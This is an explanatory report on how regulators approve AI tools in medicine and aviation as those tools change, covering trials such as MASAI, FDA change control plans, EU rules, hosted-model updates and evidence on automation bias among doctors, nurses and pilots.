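The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and screening found 29% more cancers. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, so finding more is not automatically better, and interval cancers matter for that reason. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that standard. The trial is strong evidence that AI can take over most second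 readings without making screening worse by this measure, and weaker evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

A German study provides some reassurance that the result is not limited to Sweden or to one product. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 463,000 women at 12 sites that used different software. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the AI and 5.7 when they didn't, with a similar rate of recalls. Because the radiologists chose when to use it, this comparison is less reliable than a randomised one.

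These results support the change of tier fairly directly. When used as a second look, the old software gave radiologists more work and women more false alarms, with almost no benefit. Letting the newer AI replace a specified reading is justified because researchers tested it in exactly that role. MASAI does not show that a programme could drop the remaining radiologist from the low-risk mammograms, and justifying that would require another trial.

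### Ending human review after 250 cases

Utah is trying a quicker way to move an AI up a tier. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The AI asks the patient questions and decides whether to renew one of about 190 common medicines, excluding opioids and other drugs prone to abuse. Under the launch terms, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the AI can renew medicines in that class without a doctor approving each one first.

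This approach could reduce the danger of patients running out of medicine while they wait for a routine appointment, and the review produces evidence from real patients. Counting each drug class separately is also sensible, because an AI that handles blood pressure tablets well may be less reliable with thyroid drugs.

But if doctors find no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2% (3 ÷ 250, using the approximation above), or up to 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. The reviewers may also miss some errors. If they catch only half, the true rate could be as high as about 2.4%. Even reviewers who caught every error would need to check about 3,000 cases in a row without finding one to rule out an error rate above one in 1,000.

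Whether 250 cases are enough depends on how much harm an error causes. If most errors mean that a patient gets one more month of a harmless tablet, an error rate of 1% may be tolerable, since doctors make mistakes with renewals too. The same rate would be far too high if the errors were concentrated among patients whose kidneys had begun to fail. Such patients might be so rare that the first 250 cases included only two or three. A safer rule would require a minimum number of difficult cases as well as a total, and would keep sending a random sample to doctors after the threshold was reached. If doctors reviewed 5% of the next 10,000 renewals, an error rate of 1% would mean about five errors among the 500 they checked.

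### One version, one setting

A trial tests one version of a tool in one place. MASAI used a single version of Transpara, with Swedish radiologists in a programme that recalls about 2% of women. American radiologists recall roughly 10%, and they normally read alone, so there is no second reading for AI to replace. An American clinic could not assume it would get the same results.

This is harder when software changes before a trial of it ends. The trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and the researchers needed two years of follow-up after the last screening to count interval cancers, so the final results came almost five years after the start. By then the maker had released newer versions of the software, which are probably better but which the trial did not test. General-purpose chatbots change far more often, and the results of a five-year trial of one would apply to a product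 that no longer existed. Approving tools in proportion to reliance therefore works best for tools that do a narrow job and change slowly, unless authorities also find a way to approve the changes.

Approving a tool also requires access to its maker's evidence. A regulator can ask Daedalean which flights it used for training, but the company behind a flight-planning app that connects to someone else's language model may be unable to say what that model was trained on. The company could still test the combined product on several thousand flights, but under EASA's proposal it would also need evidence about the training data.

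### Reliance beyond what the approval covers

The other objection is that approval changes behaviour. Suppose EASA certifies a traffic detector as an addition to looking out of the window. Pilots may reasonably take the certificate as a sign that the detector works, and spend more time looking at their instruments. Some would then stop looking outside, even though the evidence showed only that the detector was good enough to help an attentive pilot.

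EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. But applicants can only answer with a forecast, because no one yet has years of experience using the product.

An authority could instead measure reliance after approval and adjust the tier. For an app that summarises notams, the maker could record how often pilots open the original text. If they open it for 80% of notices, the summary is still an aid, but if they open it for only 3%, they depend on the summary almost completely, and the authority should ask for the evidence that such dependence requires or have the maker change the app. Pilots may open a notice without reading it, so this measure would understate their reliance on the tool.

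## How approval can apply to software that keeps changing

When an authority approves a tool, its evidence describes the version it tested. The next version may be better on average and still worse for some users. Suppose a program that reads scans gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right. The maker retrains it, and the new version gets 930 right. The update may have fixed 30 cases and broken none, but it may also have fixed 70 and broken 40:

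| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 860 | 40 |
| **Old version wrong** | 70 | 30 |

An update can raise a model's accuracy from 90% to 93% and still get 40 cases wrong that the old version got right. If those cases are scattered and minor, the update is probably still worth having. If most of them are scans of children, a children's hospital now has a worse product than the one the authority approved. Updates to ordinary software can break things too, but a programmer who changes one function can often work out which others depend on it. Retraining can change much of a model at once, and the maker has to test it to find out what broke.

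A product can also change without retraining. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a device built on generative AI can change through its underlying model, prompts (the standing instructions its maker gives the model), guardrails or user interface. An approval that names only the model would not cover changes to the other three.

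Authorities can freeze the approved version, authorise changes in advance, or leave the tool unapproved and have someone confirm every result.

### Freezing the approved version

ESBMC is a program that uses mathematical analysis to search other software for errors. Researchers at the University of Manchester and the Federal University of Amazonas develop it and often add features. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, consider what it would take to qualify the program under DO-330 for use on an aircraft project. Qualification would involve specifying what ESBMC should do and what it does not cover, planning its verification, setting up a process for reporting and resolving faults, and making sure everyone on the project uses the qualified version. Each release that changes what the program can do might then need requalification.

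Dantas and colleagues suggest qualifying a stable configuration with its features frozen, while research continues on a separate, unqualified branch. They report that the companies AbsInt and AdaCore already do this with a code analyser and a compiler. Somebody would have to maintain the frozen configuration for decades, and they propose that a company such as VeriBee, which Cordeiro co-founded, might do it.

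This arrangement keeps the authority's evidence applicable to the product that people use, but it delays improvements and corrections. If qualifying a tool takes 1,000 hours, the illustrative figure used earlier, requalifying 12 monthly releases would take 12,000 hours a year. Requalifying once a year would take only 1,000 hours, but certified projects would then wait about six months on average for an improvement. If the researchers fix a fault that made ESBMC miss certain errors, users of the frozen version still have the fault and must requalify early or find those errors some other way.

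The conditions in which people use a tool can change even after the tool is frozen. A program trained on images from one generation of scanners may do worse when a hospital buys new ones. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that American quality rules for medical devices call for verification after release when the design changes, whereas the performance of generative AI may drift without any discrete modification. Someone therefore has to keep measuring a frozen tool's performance.

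Nuclear plants may find it especially hard to deal with how quickly AI changes. In September 2024 the American, Canadian and British nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI that cover the challenges of such fast-developing technologies, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The next month the NRC published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which it found generally sufficient to accommodate AI, although some areas might need clarification or more guidance. But applying these rules may still be slow. If a plant verifies a program beforehand, as the NQA-1 quality standard allows, it cannot assume that the evidence holds for a substantially different version. If the model changes every month, the plant may find it easier to verify each result.

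Language models are also harder to freeze than ordinary programs. Safety standards assume that a verification tool gives the same output for the same input, and Dantas and colleagues list three ways in which a language model may not:

- **The same version gives different answers on different runs.** Developers can turn off the model's random choice of words and fix the starting point of its random numbers, but the computers that run it may still introduce some variation.
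- **A new version gives different answers.** Developers can insist on a particular version, or keep a set of past results labelled by version and look for answers that have got worse.
- **A small change in wording changes the answer.** This is the hardest to control, because two engineers who ask the same thing in different words may get different results from a perfectly frozen model.

### Authorising changes in advance

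In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit powers to authorise predetermined change control plans, under which makers can release specified updates without a new application. The powers cover medical devices whether or not they use AI. The plans are optional, and they are for changes that would otherwise generally need a new application. The FDA explained how to write one for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued the guidance in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the new edition also covers the cases in which a change still triggers a new application. Both editions recommend three parts, which the 2024 text describes in detail:

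- **The description of modifications** lists each planned change and the reason for it. The maker states how often updates will come, whether software or people will put them into effect, and whether every customer will get the same ones. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify.
- **The modification protocol** explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The protocol sets the acceptance limits in advance. The test data should be separate from the training data and should generally come from several different sites.
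- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some groups of patients. It also considers how the changes affect one another and what they would do in combination.

The FDA recommends testing each update against both the original device and the most recent version. A limit measured from the original keeps small losses from adding up to a large one. If each update only had to be within one percentage point of the version before it, ten updates could all pass while the program went from detecting 92% of cases to detecting 82%.

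If an update fails to meet its limits, the maker should record the failure and not release the update. The maker may repeat the test if the cause is unrelated to the plan. The FDA also asks how the maker will prevent bias when it reuses test data. If a company tests 20 candidate versions on one set of cases and releases the best, that version may have scored highest by chance.

A plan can also cover software that updates itself. The FDA says it will consider such plans and suggests that makers limit how far these updates can go. EASA's proposed aviation rules, by contrast, would exclude systems that keep learning in use.

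### What falls outside a plan

Changes in a plan must keep the device within its intended use and should generally keep it to the same conditions and patients. Within those limits, a maker can plan to retrain the device on new data to improve accuracy, let it accept the same kind of input from more machines, or improve its performance for a group of patients it already covers.

The FDA gives hypothetical examples of changes that would need a new application. One device analyses photographs of skin lesions for primary care providers, and its plan lets the maker add smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The maker would need a new application to add a thermographic camera, which records heat, or to release a version for patients, whose use of the device would bring risks that the plan did not consider. Another program flags X-rays that may show a misplaced feeding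 tube. If its maker also trains it to find collapsed lungs, the maker would need a new application even if the accuracy is the same, because the plan did not include that function.

The maker also has to follow the planned method. In another example, the plan for a program that recommends ventilator settings allows retraining for patients with a particular condition. The maker retrains the program but cannot use the protocol's reference standard (the agreed way of deciding the right answer), so it substitutes another. The change then needs a new application, even if the new standard is reasonable, because otherwise a maker could choose a test after seeing which one its update passed. Departing from the plan generally puts the device in breach of federal law, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

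The FDA authorises a plan for a specific version of a device. In a webinar on the guidance, *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials said that a maker who significantly changes the device in a way the plan does not cover must apply again and re-establish the plan. Changing the plan itself generally requires an application too. The guidance warns that a change suitable for one device's plan may not be suitable for another's, and that some changes may not be suitable for any plan.

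### What users must be told

The FDA says that a device's labelling should state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan for changes, and that updates may affect its performance, its inputs or how people use it. After an update, the maker should describe what changed, how the device now performs and what data supported the change. The maker should explain how users will learn of updates, for example through a version history. The device's public summary should include the planned changes, the tests and the performance an update must reach, though makers can withhold trade secrets. Congress has authorised the FDA to require labelling that users need to use the device safely as it changes.

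The FDA also asks makers some questions that matter a great deal to hospitals. Can users decline an update, or read its new labelling before they install it? Can the maker restore the previous version? If the new version would give a clinically different result for an earlier patient, will anyone tell the patient or the doctor? These are points to consider, so a plan won't necessarily answer them all, and a hospital would be wise to ask them before buying.

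### A worked example with numbers

One of the FDA's examples is an intensive care alarm that uses AI to detect when a patient is becoming unstable. The plan for this alarm allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the alarm stays about as good at detecting real emergencies. The FDA's example uses letters where a real plan would have numbers.

Suppose the original alarm detects 92% of emergencies and gives a false alarm in 20% of the stable periods in the test. The plan allows slightly lower detection in return for fewer false alarms. Because testing a limited number of patients gives an uncertain result, its limits apply to the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the result. The maker tests a retrained version on 2,000 emergencies, 200 of them in patients over 80, and on 5,000 stable periods.

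| Measure | Limit in the plan | Result for the update | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies detected | Lower end at least 90% | 91.5% | 90.3% to 92.7% |
| Emergencies detected in patients over 80 | Lower end at least 85% | 91.0% | 87.0% to 95.0% |
| Stable periods with a false alarm | Upper end at most 16% | 14.0% | 13.0% to 15.0% |

The update passes all three tests. The maker can release it, revise the labelling, tell users and file the results without a new application.

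If the maker had tested only 400 emergencies and again detected 91.5%, the interval would have run from about 88.8% to 94.2%, and the update would have failed. A maker that wants to use its plan therefore has to collect enough cases.

A second retrained version gives the same results on these tests, but the maker notices that it can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The maker needs a new application for that claim because the plan contains no test of predictions, and because a nurse may respond differently to a warning of future instability than to an alarm about instability that has already begun. This case follows the FDA's example.

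A third version detects only 90.5% of emergencies, with an interval from 89.2% to 91.8%, but cuts false alarms to 5%. Some hospitals might accept that trade-off, because staff who hear fewer false alarms may respond faster to real ones. The maker can't release this version under the plan, but it could ask the FDA to authorise the trade-off in a new application.

Even the version that passed may miss emergencies that the original would have detected. It detected 1,830 of the 2,000 emergencies, whereas the original, at 92%, would have detected 1,840. The new version might have missed only ten that the original caught, or it might have missed 100 that the original caught and caught 90 that the original missed. A maker could guard against this by adding a requirement to the protocol, for example that the update must detect at least 98% of the emergencies that the original detected.

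### The European Union's rule

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, also allows for changes determined in advance. A high-risk system needs an assessment before sale and a new one after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan for, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn after sale is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

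The Act's approach is close to the FDA's, but the Act gives much less detail about what a provider's plan should contain. The FDA asks for a protocol with acceptance limits for each change. Under the Act, providers and assessors will depend more on standards and guidance to decide how specific a plan has to be.

As passed in 2024, the EU AI Act would have applied its high-risk rules to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest.

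### Can a plan cover replacing the underlying model?

Many new medical products are built on a foundation model, a general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually supplied by another company. A product's maker may want to replace the model with its successor, which could be much more capable. The FDA's 2024 guidance does not mention foundation models. It allows changes to a model's architecture if the maker justifies each one, but the maker should also explain how it will collect the training data and retrain the model. A company that buys access to someone else's model can rarely explain this, especially for a successor that does not exist yet.

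A plan could instead specify the test and accept any model that passes it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies get medical software cleared, describes these plans as getting "your tests pre-approved". This could work for a narrow task, such as only copying the drug and dose from a prescription into a form. Every test case then has one right answer, and the maker can test each new model on thousands of prescriptions.

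It is much less convincing for a model that talks to patients about their symptoms. No set of tests can include everything patients might say, and a new model may fail in ways the original tests did not cover. The old test questions may also be in the new model's training data, in which case it would score well without being any better with patients. Innolitics reports that the FDA recognises this problem with public tests. A maker can reduce it by keeping some test cases private.

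According to Innolitics, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI suggests retesting a modified device on the same capabilities as the original, with a change control plan as one way to do so. The FDA asks separately how to handle changes that the model's supplier initiates. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also asks how the rules should apply when the device maker does not control the model. The FDA took comments until 19 October. Its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. For now, a maker who wants to use a change control plan to replace a foundation model would have to persuade the FDA case by case, and would have a much better chance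 if the device performs a narrow task.

The paper also suggests that suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information about a model with the FDA, including where its training data came from and what notice they promise to give of updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications, which would help those that cannot answer the FDA's questions about a supplier's model. The file would not make the model an approved component, because makers would still have to show that their own devices are safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The paper acknowledges that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose such information.

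Another idea in the paper is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that would profit from building such monitoring systems, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch measures one frozen version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The approach also raises an ethical problem, since monitoring may detect a failure only after it has harmed someone.

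### When a supplier changes or retires a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its supplier's computers, and the product sends it questions over the internet, so the supplier can change the model without the product's maker doing anything. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* lists this among the reasons such products are hard to test, and Dantas and colleagues name "silent model updates" as a cause of inconsistent results.

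In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime. The March version got 84% right and the June version 51%. Both versions are long obsolete, and the drop may have had more to do with which answer each tended to give than with mathematical ability. But for someone who relied on the answers, a product with the same name had become much worse at that task within three months.

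An unannounced change to a model undermines an approval that covers only a fixed version, because the evidence no longer describes the model in use. It is also a problem for a maker with a change control plan, because the FDA expects the maker to test a change before releasing it, and patients may receive the new model's answers before the maker knows it exists.

A maker can repeat a test every night to catch a supplier changing a model without notice. Innolitics asked the FDA in October 2024 whether this would be enough. Nightly testing should catch a large change quickly, but it can easily miss one that affects few cases. If an update breaks one case in 1,000, a random set of 500 test cases has only about a 39% chance of including a broken one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), and rerunning the same 500 does not improve the odds. A set of 3,000 cases would raise the chance to about 95%. The maker could also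 look for any change in the answers, right or wrong, though a language model's wording may vary from night to night even if the model has not changed.

The maker also needs to decide what happens when the test fails. It could switch the product off or, as with a GPS receiver that loses its integrity monitoring, move it to a lower tier in which users must confirm every answer. Hospitals would need staff and procedures ready for that.

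A better protection is to fix the model version by contract. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate this now, along with notice of any changes. But the fixed version lasts only as long as the supplier keeps running it. If a supplier gives six months' notice that it will retire a model, and testing and authorising a replacement takes nine months, the maker has no approved product for three months. It also can't go back to the old version if the new one performs poorly.

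A maker can avoid this by running its own copy of a model that the developer has published for download. It can then keep the approved version as long as it likes, but it has to pay for the computers and keep them secure. It may also have to accept a less capable model. For a narrow task that the model already does well, this is probably worthwhile.

### Why confirming each result is not fully immune

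If the pilot checks every answer against the official forecast, the tool's version appears not to matter. This may be the only workable arrangement for a general chatbot that changes often.

With experience, people learn where a tool tends to go wrong and check those cases most carefully. An update can make that knowledge out of date.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested how updating an AI affects the decisions people make with it. Participants decided whether objects on a simulated production line were defective, with the help of an AI's recommendations. The AI made mistakes in a consistent pattern, so participants could learn when to trust it. Partway through, the researchers replaced it with a more accurate version. The team benefited if the new version kept to the pattern people had learned, but could do worse than before if it made mistakes where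 the old one had been reliable, even though it was right more often overall.

In an invented example, pilots ask a chatbot about icing. The old version gives 20 wrong answers in 1,000, 16 of them about mountain routes. Pilots have learned this, so they check those answers thoroughly and catch 95% of the errors. For other routes, they only glance at the forecast and catch 50%. An update then fixes most of the mountain errors but introduces some elsewhere.

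| | Errors on mountain routes | Errors on other routes | Total errors | Errors that pass the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 16 | 4 | 20 | 2.8 |
| New version, same checking habits | 2 | 10 | 12 | 5.1 |

The updated chatbot makes 40% fewer errors, but nearly twice as many errors reach the pilot's decision. If pilots checked every route as thoroughly as they check the mountain routes, the update would help, and only 0.6 errors would reach the decision.

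The participants in the experiment were not professionals, the task was simple, and the researchers designed the AI's mistakes to follow a pattern that people could learn. A real tool's errors may be so irregular that its users never learn when to expect them, in which case an update would make less of their knowledge obsolete. The experiment shows that a better tool can make a team perform worse, but not how often this happens in cockpits or hospitals.

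Bansal and colleagues also examined how often the problem might arise with real data. They measured an update's compatibility as

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right.

For the scan-reading program at the start of this section, the figure is 860 ÷ 900, or about 96%. In three tasks, predicting reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, researchers found that ordinary retraining did not reliably produce compatible updates. They then penalised the new version during training for errors on cases the old version had got right. This made updates more compatible, though beyond a certain point it reduced accuracy somewhat. Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) later applied the idea to language models in *MUSCLE*, reducing the number of newly broken cases by up to 40% when they updated from one version of Meta's Llama to the next.

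Some forms of confirmation don't depend on users' habits. For example, software that compares the chatbot's altitudes with the official forecast applies the same test to each version. An update can still disrupt this check if it changes the format of the answers. A program that looks for altitudes in feet may find nothing to compare if the new version gives them as flight levels. It should then raise an alarm instead of passing the answer.

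People who check a tool's answers need to know when it has changed and, if possible, where it has got worse. A notice that accuracy has improved from 98% to 98.8% would encourage the pilots in the example to relax, whereas a warning that errors are now more common on routes outside the mountains would help them see where to look. A supplier can give such a warning only if it has compared the two versions case by case on that kind of question, which the supplier of a general chatbot may never have done for icing. Without that information, the safest course is to check every answer thoroughly for a while after each update, which pilots would have to do almost constantly if the model changed every few weeks.

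## Whether people catch the tool's errors

Pilots who know where a chatbot tends to go wrong can check it well, at least until the next update, which may change the errors it makes. Sceptics argue that people stop checking a tool that is usually right, so requiring someone to check it gives false assurance. They add that this person can then be blamed when the tool causes harm.

### The sceptics' case

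*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies on algorithms that, for example, match faces for the police or predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The weakest policies only restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others leave the final decision to a person's discretion. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, in which the person is free to disagree, understands how the algorithm works and considers all the relevant information. All three kinds of policy assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green concluded that most research contradicts this assumption, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

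Catching the tool's errors is difficult partly because of the task itself. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that this is harder than making the prediction from scratch.

A case in Detroit illustrates the argument about blame. Police arrested the wrong man after a false match, and both the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief called the investigation sloppy but had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had not chosen the system, and they would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches.

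Green also shows how a rule of this kind can remove any reason to use the tool, by never letting it change a decision. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that scores the risk of reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

This evidence doesn't apply directly to every safety-critical decision. Unlike a judge, who can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend, a pilot can look up the icing forecast. Green's argument is therefore stronger against schemes in which a professional weighs the tool's advice than against those in which someone compares it with a second source, although even an easy comparison doesn't help if people skip it.

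Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, makes a similar case about nuclear regulation, where reviewers may soon use AI to summarise long submissions and check them against the rules. Reviewers have months, so they don't face the pressure of a cockpit emergency, but Stein worries that they may gradually stop checking the tool's work. If a tool is right about 99% of its findings, a reviewer who checks 100 of them has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding no error, and may reasonably start to doubt that checking is worthwhile. Reviewers who stop checking also lose practice, and each may assume that a colleague has looked. Regulators have so far made little use of AI in this way, so Stein relies on evidence from other fields.

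### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows the tool's wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it. For example, a pilot takes off because the chatbot reported a clear route, even though a forecast of ice is open on the same screen. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the tool gave no warning. For example, a pilot lands on a closed runway because the AI summary left out the closure.

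People can make errors of commission even when they know better. Stein describes experiments in which pilots said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but then did so in the simulator. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of American Patriot missile batteries fired on a British and an American aircraft that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. A later analysis attributed the errors to unwarranted trust in the system, which it traced more to training and organisational culture than to the individual crews.

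Most of the experiments described below gave people wrong advice and counted how many followed it, so they provide more evidence about errors of commission than about errors of omission.

### Explanations and a biased model

An experiment published in JAMA in 2023 tested whether clinicians can recognise bad advice by looking at the reasons for it. It involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They were given the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician first judged two cases alone, then six with predictions from an AI, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in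 health care* (2023). In three of the six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a coloured map of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. Clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time. The table shows by how many percentage points the AI raised or lowered their accuracy. The figure for biased AI with explanations comes from Stein.

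| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its explanatory maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood the map had good reason to ignore the prediction, but the explanations made only a small difference, which could have been due to chance.

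This casts doubt on the idea that a professional can safely use unapproved software after reviewing its reasons. It isn't a direct test of the FDA's exemption, which doesn't cover software that analyses X-rays. A bright patch on an X-ray also gives a doctor much less to check than a cited guideline does.

Showing people a tool's written reasoning has not clearly helped them catch its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases in stages, first seeing a language model's answer and then its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, the doctors' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, so they support the direction of the effect but give almost no information about its size.

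### Experienced readers and false suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
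|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The earlier arithmetic used catch rates of 90% and 50% for a tool's errors. Even the very experienced radiologists caught slightly under 50%. If a tool gave 20 wrong answers in 1,000 uses, very experienced readers would miss about 11 of them at similar catch rates, and inexperienced readers would miss about 16.

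The radiologists also gave the wrong rating in about a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right, so they were not simply copying the suggestions. Because they saw a suggestion for every mammogram, the experiment can't show how many of the 12 with wrong suggestions they would have rated correctly on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, calls the experiment the clearest estimate of automation bias but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. A real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would soon lose its users' trust. Radiologists using a more accurate product would see fewer errors but might be less alert to them.

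A smaller study suggests that enough experience can sometimes fully protect people from being misled by an AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without an AI that sometimes raised false alarms. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 when it raised false alarms. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable in both cases. With so few readers, the result may depend heavily on who took part.

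### Doctors and wrong answers from chatbots

Newer trials have used language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested doctors with training in AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either correct suggestions or ones with serious errors. About 70% of each group consulted the model, and the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

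A 20-hour course did not fully protect doctors from the chatbot's bad advice, even though they were free to ignore it. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. It also had no group working without AI, so it shows that doctors did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not how doctors given bad advice compare with doctors given none.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, published in June 2026, reports a trial of a remedy. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. The rating was the average from three language models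 of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging because the traffic light, somewhat like the integrity monitor in a GPS receiver, directs the doctor's attention to the answers that most need it. But the doctors received both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to detect because the researchers planted them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, other models may make the same one.

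### When nurses check each other

For decades, many hospitals have required two nurses to confirm a medicine before a patient gets it. Researchers distinguish two kinds of check. In an independent check, the nurses work separately, each from the prescription. In a primed check, one nurse gives the other information that may influence the answer, such as "That's 5 milligrams, isn't it?"

Observers in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these:

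| What the nurses did when the policy required a double-check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses almost always double-checked when the policy required it, but hardly ever in the way that was meant to justify the policy. Where it was required, double-checking was not significantly linked to fewer errors. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

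Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses for which the policy didn't require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses than for those they did not double-check. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have a reason to, though the doses they picked may have differed in other ways. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well such checks work.

In a simulation published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines that included planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs that checked independently. Single nurses caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs caught 77.7%. If one nurse's misses had been unrelated to the other's, the pairs would have caught about 89% (1 − 0.337²). Some errors were probably hard for everyone, which would explain part of the shortfall.

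Another explanation is "social loafing", in which people make less effort when they share a task. Early-career nurses caught more errors when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair, and working in pairs did not significantly help them overall. Experienced nurses improved from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs. Pairs took about five minutes longer to check each set of medicines.

An earlier simulation, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), also found that pairs of nurses caught more errors than single nurses but still missed many. Some researchers want hospitals to stop requiring double-checks. They point to a hospital programme that removed compulsory double-checks for high-risk medicines. Errors and deaths did not increase among 4,417 children over 40 months (Hospital + Healthcare, *Outdated, overused and ineffective*).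 The old rule is therefore unlikely to have had a large benefit, though fatal errors are so rare that a small increase could go unnoticed.

A pilot who asks the chatbot first and then opens the forecast is making a primed check. The priming matters little if the pilot only has to compare 9,000 feet with 6,000, but if the forecast is ambiguous, the pilot may look for a reading that fits the chatbot's answer.

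### Which remedies work?

**Recording one's own judgement first** has some direct support. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. For findings that could affect a nuclear safety case, Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer assess the evidence before seeing the AI's conclusion.

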